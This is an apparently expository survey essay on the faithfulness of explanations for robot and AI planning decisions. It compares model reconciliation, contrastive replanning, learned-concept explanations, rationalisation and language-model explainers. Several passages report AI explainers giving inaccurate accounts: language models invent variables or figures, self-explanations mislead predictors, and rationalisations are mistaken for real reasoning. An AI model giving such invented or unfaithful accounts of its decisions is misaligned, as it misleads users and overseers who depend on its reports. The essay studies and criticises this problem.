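Removing a fact from M_R and planning again directly tests whether that fact affected the choice. With the full M_R, every lowest-cost plan for Fetch includes a tuck. Without the arm rule, the robot still has to lower its torso before it moves, but it can do so by either tucking or crouching, at a cost of 1 each. The robot's original plan therefore remains optimal at a cost of 4, but it is now tied with picking up, crouching, moving and putting down.

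Whether the robot would still tuck depends on how its planner breaks ties. It might take whichever action comes first in a file, or choose by random seed. No explanation built from M_R can include the tie-breaking rule, because modellers deliberately leave such rules out. Fox and colleagues cite the planning researcher McDermott's maxim that models should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that they should describe what an agent can do and leave the planner to decide how to search.

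The same test on the other two statements gives a surprising result.

| Statement | Enough by itself to make the plan optimal in M_H? | The robot's plan after deleting the statement from M_R |
|---|---|---|
| Arm rule | yes | optimal, tied with a plan that crouches |
| Torso rule | no | optimal |
| Tuck effect | no | fails, torso still raised |

The arm rule can convince the human by itself, even though the plan stays optimal without it. Of the three statements, only the tuck effect is essential to the plan, and it isn't enough to convince the human. Chakraborti and colleagues called the arm rule "necessary and sufficient" for making the plan optimal in the human's model. It is sufficient, but their own smallest monotonic explanation, which consists of the torso rule and the tuck effect, shows that it isn't necessary. They also wrote that a monotonic explanation reconciles every aspect of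 the model that produced the plan, yet theirs leaves out the arm rule, the only statement that favours tucking over crouching.

Tests of faithfulness in machine learning can conflict in the same way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared tests of explanations that pick out the important parts R of an input x. Let s(x) be the score that the system gives its answer, such as a probability. Two of the tests are

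sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the parts in R),
comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the parts in R).

An explanation does well if it has a low sufficiency score, which means the cited parts can support the answer on their own, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means removing them weakens the answer. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They think this happens because a list of important features is ambiguous. It could mean that the decision depended on those features or that they are enough to support it. Until someone specifies which meaning is intended, there is no definite claim to check for accuracy.

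Completeness in model reconciliation is a kind of sufficiency test. The edits have to be enough when combined with everything else the human believes, including mistaken beliefs. Deleting a statement from M_R tests for dependence, which the definition of a complete explanation doesn't require.

The human's foil was a shorter plan in which Fetch simply picks up the block, moves and puts it down. Without the arm rule, that plan would still fail because the torso is raised. The arm rule determines whether the robot tucks or crouches, which the human didn't ask about. A fuller answer would be that the robot needs its arm tucked and its torso down, and that either requirement alone rules out the shorter plan. Khan's removal procedure would also miss this answer. It would drop whichever of the two rules it tested first, since the shorter plan would still fail without it, and report only the other.

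Credit can also be divided among overlapping causes. US lenders that refuse a loan must state their principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing them. The procedure starts with an approved applicant's profile, changes each factor in turn to the refused applicant's value, and averages each factor's effect on the score over every possible order. The same calculation works for Fetch if M_H is the starting point, M_R is the end point, and the score is 1 when the robot's plan is optimal and 0 otherwise. The arm rule and the tuck effect then each get half the credit, and the torso rule gets none. However, as Shanklin and colleagues say of the bank's version, the mathematics doesn't show that averaging is the right way to identify a principal reason.

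Judging faithfulness against the computation can give yet another result. A planner might check an action's preconditions in the order listed and stop at the first one that fails. The 2017 paper lists the arm rule before the torso rule, so this planner would reject the human's three-action plan because of the arm rule and never check the torso rule. The explanation would be faithful to the computation, even though the human's plan would have failed even without the arm rule. If an engineer swapped the two lines in the file, the planner would reject the plan because of the torso rule instead.

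### Why, not how

The search robot that repeats a route an engineer stored the day before is a more extreme case. It sets off toward P2 no matter which fact is deleted from its map. The blocked passage and the clear one may have mattered to the engineer, but they had no effect on what the robot did that day. The usual explanation is therefore faithful to the model, but not to the robot's choice or its computation.

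Defenders of model reconciliation can reply that it was never meant to describe the computation. In their later empirical paper, Chakraborti and colleagues wrote that model-based explanations explain why a decision was made, rather than how, by citing "the knowledge that engendered" it.

But "engendered" refers to how the plan came about, and checking a finished plan against the model doesn't reveal that. The reply is more convincing if it claims only that the explanation shows why the plan is a good one. Fox and colleagues distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining why a planner made its decisions, and a commander who only has to approve a route may well need only the first.

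The commander needs more when circumstances change. If a fire breaks out between P2 and P3 and appears on the robot's map, a robot that plans will look for another route, but one that replays a stored route will drive toward the fire. The explanation gave the commander good reason to expect a robot that plans.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, want much more from robots that work among people. They argue that a robot's explanation should accurately represent how the robot came to act, what purposes it was pursuing and which social norms it took into account. It may leave causes out, since no explanation can include all of them, but any cause it mentions must have contributed to the robot's action. By that standard, the arm rule would be an acceptable explanation from some planners but not from others.

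Arnold and colleagues' requirement about norms goes beyond the 2017 definition. They describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked the kerb ramp while waiting at a crossing, leaving a student in a wheelchair stuck in the street. Its makers promised to change the robot's mapping. If the robot then announced that it was leaving room for wheelchair users, it would be citing its makers' concern, when the robot itself has only a different map. Arnold and colleagues call explanations that cite norms "crass and manipulative" when those norms don't guide the system. Model reconciliation would avoid this fault by reporting the map entry, which is true of M_R, but it would not explain why the entry is there, which a passer-by may want to know.

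Arnold and colleagues prefer to build the norms into the planner. In their example, a robot shopper is instructed to leave the shop with as many items as possible and not to shoplift, and it can afford either a pair of glasses or a watch. Each instruction has a priority, and avoiding violations of a lower-priority instruction, however many, never justifies violating a higher-priority one. If the robot leaves with only the watch, it can truthfully say that taking the glasses too would have been shoplifting, because the rule against shoplifting determined its choice. The method works only for norms written in formal logic, and the researchers acknowledge that it is still too slow for many real situations.

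### Faithfulness as successful prediction

If a faithful explanation reveals what a decision depended on, it should help people to predict other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test for language models that explain their own answers. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient and guesses what the first model will say, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

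gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A gain of 1 means that the explanation allows perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that it misleads. The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features, most of them drawn from real data on subjects such as health, income and employment. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with gains of 11% to 37%, but about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, on the principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

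This test suits robots because it needs no access to the planner's code, and it would catch the robot with the stored route as soon as someone included a case with a fire on that route. It would have trouble with the arm rule, though. Someone who has learned that rule will correctly predict that Fetch tucks its arm on the way to any new destination. But if engineers fitted a wider base that made it safe to drive with the arm out, the same person would expect the robot to drive off without tucking, when it would still have to lower its torso first. The arm rule's score therefore depends on how many cases of each kind the test contains. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of cases.

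A deeper objection is that prediction doesn't require knowledge of causes. Arnold and colleagues repeat an old example from the philosophy of science: given the angle of the sun, you can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. In one of the 2026 experiments, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Averaged by model family, the gain was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The researchers emphasise this difference, which was consistent and suggests that models have some access to information about themselves that other models lack. But the substitutes still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the process they were explaining. A high score therefore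 shows that an explanation helps predict behaviour, but is weaker evidence that it reports the cause.

Randomness in a model's answers also limits the gain. One model, Qwen3-32B, answered so inconsistently that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 78%. The gain is an average, measured where the models had no obvious motive to mislead, so Mayne and colleagues caution that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

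### Objections to the existing tests

Other researchers doubt that the usual tests work for language models at all. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) base their criticism on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified in most tests of faithfulness.

One assumption is that two systems give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way, so a faithful method should give the same explanation for systems with the same outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, and explain its answers differently too. A planner with a fixed tie-breaking rule doesn't have this problem. But identical outputs on a single task don't imply identical reasoning, so model reconciliation passes this test of faithfulness too easily. It gives the same explanation for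 a robot that replays a stored route as for one that plans the route.

Another assumption is that similar inputs lead to similar decisions if and only if the reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's answer. In planning, a small change to a map can make a completely different route optimal, and the explanation should then change as well. Inputs therefore have to be similar in the respects that matter to the plan, which are hard to know in advance.

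The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests that delete words rely on it. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that language models may still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment is removed, and that damaged text can cause odd behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. Planning has an advantage here because M_R without one precondition is still a proper planning problem that a planner can solve optimally. But the independence assumption still fails, as the arm and torso rules show. An engineer who can inspect M_R can delete the two rules together and see the three-action plan become optimal, but each additional statement doubles the number of combinations to test.

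Because of these difficulties, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different tests rely on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given task or range of inputs, instead of asking for a yes-or-no answer, because they expect that no explanation simpler than the system it describes can be faithful everywhere. For Fetch, an engineer could report that the arm rule predicts the robot's behaviour for every destination on the map but not after a change to the robot's base.

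Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act effectively. They add this standard to faithfulness because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A commander who sends a second team along the robot's route needs the passage to be clear, whatever made the robot go that way. Leaving the robot to handle the next fire alone also requires knowing whether it plans its routes or replays old ones.

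## Explanations in terms the planner did not use

Model reconciliation needs a robot model that people can read. Every explanation of the Fetch robot's plan consisted of statements already in M_R, such as the rule that moving requires a tucked arm. Many robots have no such statements and plan with exact arm positions, or with quantities that a neural network estimates from camera images, so an explanation for a layperson has to use other terms. The guarantees of such an explanation depend on how those terms are connected to what the planner used.

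### Quoting the planner's own numbers

The method of Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, stays closest to the planner. A robot has to reach a spot in an unfamiliar building and knows only the spot's coordinates. It repeatedly chooses which frontier to explore, a frontier being a boundary between space it has seen and space it hasn't. For each frontier, a neural network estimates three numbers from a camera image: the probability P that the goal can be reached that way, the cost S of reaching it if so, and the cost E of exploring a dead end if not. The robot picks the frontier with the lowest expected cost,

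Q = D + P · S + (1 − P) · (E + Q_rest),

where D is the cost of getting to the frontier and Q_rest is the expected cost of the best remaining option after turning back.

If someone asks why the robot didn't try a different frontier, the program adjusts the network in small steps until that frontier has the lower expected cost. It then reports how the estimates changed. In one simulated maze, a green path on the floor marked the only way to the goal, but the robot headed elsewhere because it gave its own route a 98% chance of success. According to its explanation, it would have followed the green path if that estimate had been 36% and three smaller changes had been made, so an engineer can see at once that the 98% was the mistake.

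The robot compared these numbers when it chose, so the explanation is faithful to the choice. However, the program reports only the most important changes, usually four. All the estimates come from the same network and shift together, so the reported changes might not reverse the decision by themselves.

Stein also used the explanations to correct the robot, which tests whether the robot's behaviour depends on what they cite. In 50 simulated trials where the trained robot had done especially badly, the program generated one explanation at a bad decision and made the change it described permanent. The average distance travelled fell from 124 to 94 when the explanation could use four estimates, and the correction succeeded in 37 of the trials. A simple planner that treats all unseen space as empty still did better on these trials, averaging 85. But a robot trained from scratch with the same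 procedure travelled 9.1% less than the simple planner over 1,000 trials in simulated university buildings.

Stein warns that even these terms can mislead, because the network may learn to give inflated probabilities that stop the robot from missing possible routes. The robot would then have used the number in "a 90% chance of reaching the goal", but the number would not be a real forecast. The explanation also leaves out what in the image led to the number.

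*Neuro-Symbolic Manipulation Understanding with Enriched Semantic Event Chains* (2026) applies the same principle to systems that interpret how objects are handled. It takes explanations from the symbolic description that the system uses to select an action, and argues that this keeps them faithful. The explanations give the facts that most strongly support the action's applicability. These facts show that the action was possible, but the actions that the system rejected may have been just as possible.

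### Planning again with the foil

Contrastive replanning keeps the planner's vocabulary but changes the problem it solves. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn the human's foil into a constraint, add it to the original problem and run the same planner again. The human then compares the two plans and can add further constraints. The robot needs no estimate of M_H, but both sides must use the same names for objects and actions.

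This suits the questions people ask. When 15 participants watched plans from three domains, 157 of their 168 questions began with "why", and they most often asked why an action was in the plan. Krarup and colleagues could turn about 90% of the questions into constraints.

Suppose a Mars rover has to sample a rock but first drives to its lander, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. Each action has a cost of 1, the battery is half full, driving uses little charge, and sampling requires a charge above 75%. The operator doesn't know about the battery requirement and tries two constraints.

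| Constraint | Best plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | drive to lander, recharge, drive to rock, sample | 4 |
| Drive to the rock first | drive to rock, drive to lander, recharge, drive to rock, sample | 5 |
| Never visit the lander | no plan | – |

The operator learns that the rover can't avoid the lander and that going there first saves an action. The battery requirement is still missing from the answer, although the recharging step is a strong hint.

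Any plan for the restricted problem also solves the original one, so the alternatives are real options in M_R. The comparison depends on the planner, though, which may miss the optimal plan or, as Krarup and colleagues note, find no plan at all. If the alternative is worse, the human knows that this planner found nothing better. A better alternative reveals a mistake in the robot's plan, such as Fetch's pointless crouch. The human may also end the exchange by rejecting the robot's plan.

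One alternative plan may not be typical of all the plans that satisfy the constraint. Sarwar describes a variant that avoids this by deriving properties that must hold for any plan containing the foil. One such property might be that every plan in which the rover reaches the rock first also has it visit the rock twice.

The comparison doesn't show that the robot considered the foil when it made its original choice. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cannot address the planning process. Like model reconciliation, the method would give the same answer for a robot that plans its route and for one that replays a stored route.

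An explanation is more likely to misstate why the robot chose a plan when it compares plans by criteria the planner did not use. In *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025), a robot compares two plans, classifies one as the shortest, the safest or the closest to human preferences, and narrates the differences. If the planner had minimised only travel time, "this plan is safer" could be true and useful, but it wouldn't be the reason the robot chose the plan.

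### Leaving out detail

A full description of M_R would answer the rover's operator, but most of it would be irrelevant. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) assumes that the human's model is a correct but coarse version of M_R, with some facts missing. In the paper's rover example, the missing facts might be whether the battery is above 25%, 50% or 75%, and whether the sample store is full. An explanation restores the smallest set of facts that makes the foil fail.

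When the program removes a fact that an action requires, it marks the action's effects as uncertain. For the operator, sampling at the rock may or may not work, so driving straight there looks like a possible plan. The plan remains possible if the program restores the storage fact or the 25% threshold. It fails if the program restores the 75% threshold, because the rover starts with half a charge. The explanation is therefore that sampling requires more than 75% charge, which replanning left out.

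The rover doesn't know which facts the operator is missing, but it knows that the foil looks possible to the operator, so it can discard every version of the model in which the foil already fails. It then looks for facts that refute the foil in all of the least detailed versions that remain. Those facts will also refute it in any more detailed version, including the operator's.

With several foils, finding the smallest explanation is NP-complete, so Sreedharan and colleagues also use a faster method that repeatedly picks the fact that requires the least communication per foil refuted. In a standard rover domain, refuting four foils required restoring two facts on average. Conveying those facts took about 11 changes to the human's model, compared with about 193 for restoring everything.

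Adding detail can only rule plans out, so a refuted foil stays refuted however much more the human learns about M_R. In model reconciliation, by contrast, learning more can invalidate the smallest complete explanation. However, the 2018 definition of abstraction-based explanation counts a foil as refuted only if it fails. If the operator suggested driving to the rock first and then going back to the lander, abstraction could not refute that plan, because it works. Replanning would show that it has a cost of 5 instead of 4.

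For the original foil, the battery fact also passes the test of deleting it from M_R, because without the 75% requirement the rover would go straight to the rock at a cost of 2. Other explanations may not pass this test, because a foil can fail for several reasons and the method looks for the one that requires the least communication.

Abstraction can also introduce terms that the planner never used. In a demonstration, a Fetch robot puts away groceries but needs a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. If a layperson asks why, the explanation is that the robot can't reach. If an expert suggests gripping the jar lower down, the explanation is that the robot would hit the table. The detailed model has facts about hand positions and collision-free movements, but none called "reachable". The programmers defined that term by combining those facts. The explanation given to the layperson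 is less precise, but it follows from the facts the planner used.

### Learning the human's concepts

No such definition is available when the robot's model is a simulator or a neural network that people can't read. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) instead ask users for concepts they consider relevant and train a classifier to recognise each one in the robot's internal states. They then run the robot's model to test which concepts matter.

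One of their test cases is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent's plan is to jump over a skull and reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't simply walk left. Walking left would be fatal. To explain the failure, the program looks for a precondition that was missing:

1. It lists all the concepts that are absent from the state where walking left fails, such as "no skull on the left" and possibly "on a ladder".
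2. It takes random steps from states along the plan to find nearby situations where walking left works.
3. It discards any concept that is absent from one of these situations. If the agent can walk left without being on a ladder, being on a ladder isn't a precondition.
4. It offers a surviving concept as the explanation. If none survives, the user's vocabulary is too small.

Some foils would work but cost more than the agent's plan. For example, the researchers imagine a version of the game in which the agent could attack the skull instead of jumping. The program would sample states where the skull is on the left and record the lowest cost of attacking among them. The explanation could then be that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. For a longer foil, the program finds a small set of concepts for each step and adds up the minimum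 costs until the total exceeds the cost of the plan.

Sampling can mislead, because an irrelevant concept may happen to be present every time the action works. The program therefore calculates a confidence. Suppose that a concept is present in a share p of all states. If it is a real precondition, it must be present whenever the action works. If it is irrelevant, it should be present only with probability p. Starting from even odds, with perfect classifiers and n independent samples in which the action works and the concept is present, the probability that it is a precondition is

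1 / (1 + pⁿ).

With p = 0.5, ten samples raise the probability to 0.999. With p = 0.999, ten samples leave it at about 0.50, because the concept would almost certainly have been present anyway. The full method also accounts for classifier errors.

The program found the expected explanation in every test. Its confidence was above 0.99 in variants of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, and 0.86 for one foil in *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the other three foils it averaged only 0.50, because the preconditions were conditions such as "not on a rope", which is nearly always true. The program got these right by eliminating every other candidate, which works only if the real precondition is on the list. If it were missing, an irrelevant concept that is nearly always present could be the last one left and receive the same score. A confidence threshold high enough to reject that concept would also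 have rejected three correct explanations.

*Bridging the Gap* acknowledges that explanations in a user's own concepts can easily feed their confirmation bias, and offers the confidence score as protection. But the score only concerns whether a statement is true of the robot's model near the plan and the foil, not whether it influenced the decision.

The choice of words can also be arbitrary. Students supplied the Sokoban concepts, and many of these were correlated or even described the same thing, so two such concepts could pass the test equally well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that even faithful post-hoc explanations of language models can be arbitrary.

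Accurate classifiers don't guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) compared two predictive models, one that used explicit concepts and one whose concepts the researchers had to read off its internal states afterwards. Both recognised concepts equally well in a single observation, but the model without explicit concepts did worse when predicting several steps ahead, probably because small errors accumulated. An explanation of a long plan depends on those later steps.

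### Narrating like a human player

Rationalisation produces explanations that have no connection to the planner's model. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to explain an agent's moves in *Frogger*, a game about crossing a busy road and a river, as if a person had made them. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves. The researchers used the resulting 225 pairs to build a set of rules for generating many similar sentences. The network learned to translate a game state, a move and the resulting state into one of these sentences.

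On three maps, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences matched the right rule, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. A rule counts as right if it is the sort of thing a player would have said in that situation, so the score does not depend on why the agent moved. The network also takes the state after the move as input, so its sentences can be based on events that the agent could not have observed when it chose.

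In one version, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) gives the network the same limited view of the game as the agent. This stops the network from citing obstacles that the agent couldn't see, but it doesn't connect the explanation to the agent's choice.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationalisation need not reflect the true decision process, and suggest supplementing it with other methods when accuracy matters. They defend the approach by noting that people often lack access to their own reasons and invent plausible ones on the spot, which others accept as giving some insight. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a person's invented reason comes from the person who acted, whereas the *Frogger* explanations come from a separate network trained on other players. Language models can now produce this kind of narration for almost any task.

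### Is a reconstruction a lie?

The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, by Sreedharan and colleagues, says one could argue that learned-concept explanations are a form of lie, because the robot never explicitly used the model it communicates. Sreedharan and Kambhampati had themselves helped to develop such explanations. The book doesn't pursue the argument and, for simplicity, reserves the word "lie" for information that the agent knows to be false.

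*Bridging the Gap* had already suggested the reply that an explanation can show why one decision is better than another according to the agent's model of the task, regardless of how the agent reached its decision. The paper calls this a preference account and recommends it when a person and an agent are working together to improve a solution. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley (2019) similarly treats justified agency as a new challenge for AI researchers, related to but distinct from building agents that explain their decisions.

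The reply holds for statements such as "walking left fails when there is a skull on the left". If the statement is true, it gives the user a good reason to prefer jumping, even if the agent jumped out of habit. Offering that reason is not lying, just as a mathematician does not lie by giving a tidy proof of a result first reached by guesswork.

The objection is also too broad. If using words absent from the planner made an explanation a lie, it would be a lie to tell a layperson that a shelf is out of reach or to translate a robot's map into English. The test should be whether the statement follows from something the planner used. "Out of reach" does by definition. The statement about the skull probably does too if the agent searched its model and rejected walking left because the simulated move was fatal, since the agent then used the same fact in a form that people can't read.

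But the reply doesn't cover "I jumped because there was a skull on the left", which is a claim about what caused the decision. If the agent had learned to always jump at that spot, it would have jumped with or without the skull, and the explanation would be false even though its description of the game was accurate. Whether a reconstruction deceives therefore depends on whether the robot offers it as a reason for approving the action or as a report of why it acted.

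The book's narrower definition also has a gap, because it counts a false statement as a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. The *Frogger* network can't check its sentences against the agent's decision, so by that definition it can't lie, however wrong it is. Its designers know that the sentences aren't reports of the decision, and they are responsible for telling users so.

### Which explanations need a label

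Stein's explanations include the numbers that determined the robot's decision, so they don't need a label saying that they are reconstructions, though they need a warning if the probabilities are inflated. Abstractions don't need a label either, as long as the robot planned with the detailed model and the programmers defined any new words in terms of that model.

For contrastive replanning, careful wording matters more than a label. A robot can accurately say "The best plan I can find that goes to the rock first costs more", but it can accurately say "I rejected that plan because it costs more" only if the planner made the comparison before it chose. A robot that replays stored plans should label all such comparisons as made afterwards.

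Learned-concept explanations should always be labelled as such, and should state their confidence and that it comes from sampling. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) criticises post-hoc methods for approximating a system's outputs with a separate mechanism that has no formal connection to the original model. This is too harsh on *Bridging the Gap*, which tests its statements on the agent's own model, but users can't tell that an explanation was tested this way unless they are told.

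*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) extracts a readable logic program from a trained neural network that controls an agent, and certifies how much less reward the program earns than the network. While the network stays in control, the program is a reconstruction, and a small difference in reward doesn't prove that the two decide in the same way. If engineers let the program control the agent instead, it is no longer a reconstruction, because its rules are the actual basis of the decisions.

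Rationalisations need the most prominent label, because people readily mistake them for reports of the robot's actual reasoning. Ehsan and colleagues showed 53 participants a robot that narrated its moves with rationalisations, which contained no information about why it moved. One participant praised the robot for showing "what it's doing and why", and another felt able to get into its mind.

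## Explanations from language models and learned robot policies

Engineers now use language models to explain robots in two ways. In some robots, a planner or a set of hand-written rules chooses the action, and a language model explains it afterwards. The language model plays no part in the decision, so the quality of its explanation depends on what information engineers give it and how much they let it infer. In other robots, a single neural network writes out some reasoning and then produces the movement, but the written reasoning may not be what caused the movement.

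### Finding the reasons before wording them

A language model that explains a decision it did not make works from a prompt, which may contain the plan, the rules, the current state and a log of past events. The model has to identify which facts in the prompt affected the decision. It may cite a fact that had no effect, leave out one that did, or make one up.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) uses a different program to find the reasons. The program explains the decisions of robots that run on a behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that the robot works through repeatedly from left to right. The tips of the tree are conditions to check and actions to carry out. Some branches stop as soon as one item fails, while others try each item in turn until one succeeds.

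The program turns the tree into a causal model, which records how each variable depends on others. Engineers add what they know about the surroundings, such as how a user's attention affects response time. When someone asks "why A and not B?", the program changes each variable that could have affected the outcome, one at a time, and recalculates the consequences, running the tree's own code where necessary. It keeps the changes that turn A into B. If no single change is enough, it tries combinations up to a set size.

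One of their robots runs a memory exercise in which the user repeats a sequence of symbols. If a caregiver asks why the robot ended the exercise instead of showing the sequence again, the answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence.

The decision depended on every reason found this way, unlike the arm rule in the Fetch example. The search also works when two conditions each rule out the foil. In one small example, a variable is true only if two others are both true, and both are false. Changing either one alone makes no difference, so the program changes them together and cites both. Applied to Fetch, the same approach would cite the arm rule and the torso rule together, which Khan's removal procedure can't do.

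Love and colleagues tested their program on 200 simulated memory exercises. In each, they altered one feature of a typical user, such as setting the user's memory to zero. The robot's behaviour changed in 196 of the exercises, and the program had to explain the first change. An explanation counted as correct if its reasons included the altered feature. They then gave two language models the same information, with examples of correct explanations, and asked for either one reason or several.

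| Explainer | Named the altered variable | Runs with invented variables | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | none | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

The comparison somewhat favors the causal search. It returned almost ten reasons on average and as many as 37, so it had more chances to include the right one than a language model limited to a single reason. But Love and colleagues also checked the language models' reasons against the full list of valid ones, and at best only 59% were on it. Some invented reasons were close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", while others, such as "CompletionStatus", corresponded to nothing in the robot.

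Both language models were small enough to run on one desktop computer, and much stronger ones are available in late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. A stronger model would still be estimating the reasons for a decision from a log, whereas the causal search finds them by recalculating the decision. The search can't find a reason that depends on a link engineers left out of the causal model, and it assumes that nothing happens by chance. It got a perfect score partly because the causal model contained the simulation's own rules.

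### Leaving only the wording to the language model

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Logical inference produces the content, and a language model rewrites it. In the laboratory, a person and a robot arm inspected trays of 12 solid-state drive cases, and the person rechecked any case the robot was unsure about. For each of 18 trays, the robot recorded the number of inspections, the time taken and the number of times it had been unsure.

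The robot keeps these records in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions. It uses them to infer that one run was cheaper or faster than another. It also classifies a run as typical if each of its three values falls within the narrowest range that covers 68% of the runs.

The ontology produces text that is accurate but almost unreadable. In it, plan X has a makespan called "Plan X makespan", and the figure appears several sentences later. The language model receives this text with an instruction to shorten and simplify it while keeping the meaning. Its version compares the two plans in one sentence, then lists their times, numbers of tasks and costs.

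At the most detailed of three settings, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132, and the score on a standard readability formula rose from 48 to 85. A cut that large means the language model is removing content as well as changing the wording. The ontology can guarantee each statement in the original, but it doesn't control which statements the model keeps.

To check whether the meaning was preserved, the researchers compared how often each word occurred in the two texts, ignoring very common words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87. This measure can't detect when a statement has been reversed. "Plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" contain the same words, so they would score 1. The researchers also read through the results for anything strange and found one explanation that was 941 words long and harder to read than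 the original. They did not check the explanations fact by fact or test them with users.

Even a flawless rewrite would not explain a decision here. The runs differed because the researchers had varied the robot's confidence threshold and the order in which the person worked. No planner had compared the runs, so "plan X was cheaper" describes only how a run turned out.

### Inferring what the user has got wrong

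The wheelchair robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* relies more on the language model. It has no human model M_H, so the language model looks for the first mismatch between what the user's question implies and the robot's records. Someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the toy pineapple, for example, presumably expects it to recognise one. To answer a question, the robot therefore needs to identify only one mistaken belief, not model everything the user believes.

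The reasons come from the robot's records, but the language model matches the user's words to entries there, and a bad match produces a false explanation. In early trials, the model concluded that a "greenish mug" was in the scene because a green apple was there. It also sometimes mistook a kitchen cabinet, listed under its product name "ikea_bagganas", for an Ikea bag. The records also list the actions that the robot can perform now and those that a missing precondition blocks. If the language model finds no match for an action on either list, the robot tells the user that it has not learned that action, which is wrong whenever the model has overlooked a match.

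The researchers ran 40 test situations three times each. An answer counted as correct if it matched one they had written in advance, for example by naming the right missing precondition. One researcher graded the answers, and so did the same language model that had produced the explanations. Their grades agreed closely, and the reported accuracy is the average of the two. Accuracy was 100% for undetected objects and 79% for missing preconditions. Accuracy on missing preconditions rose to 92% when the prompt included a dictionary of odd names. Advice on where to move the wheelchair for a better view was correct 78% of the time.

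The same language model did considerably worse with only a camera image and some general background. This is expected, because the explanation depends on the robot's records. If the robot has recorded an open microwave as closed, a faithful explanation of why it won't use the microwave has to report that error, but the image shows only that the microwave is open.

### Letting the language model run the planner

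In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026), the language model can also run experiments. The simulated rover, inspired by NASA's VIPER mission, has 24 hours to drill at three sites and search at least 190 metres of ground along the way. Its planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which compares routes by simulating many ways each might continue. When a scientist types a question, the language model can consult the mission documents and the planner's code and results. It can also rerun the planner with a new start time, different drill sites or a different order of visits.

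This is essentially Krarup and colleagues' contrastive replanning with a chat interface added. The rover's original route took 20.15 hours. When the researchers forced it to visit the sites in another order, the new route took 24.45 hours, which is over the limit.

The language model is instructed to make a factual claim only if it comes from a tool or the question. The researchers tested four versions on 115 questions, four times each. They defined faithfulness as the share of factual claims supported by the simulation data and tool outputs. GPT-5.4 scored 26.7% when it saw only the question and 56.1% with the instructions added. Tools raised the score to 72.6%, and access to documents and code raised it to 90.9%.

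Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged these answers. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a 50-answer sample, just above the researchers' threshold for trusting a judge. When the two models swapped roles, Claude's answers scored 65.3%, but that score is unreliable because GPT-5.4, as judge, agreed with the human labels only half the time. The researchers did find invented details in Claude's answers. When asked how much time the rover had to spare, Claude added that the third drilling segment contributed 1.4 hours, a number that no tool had produced.

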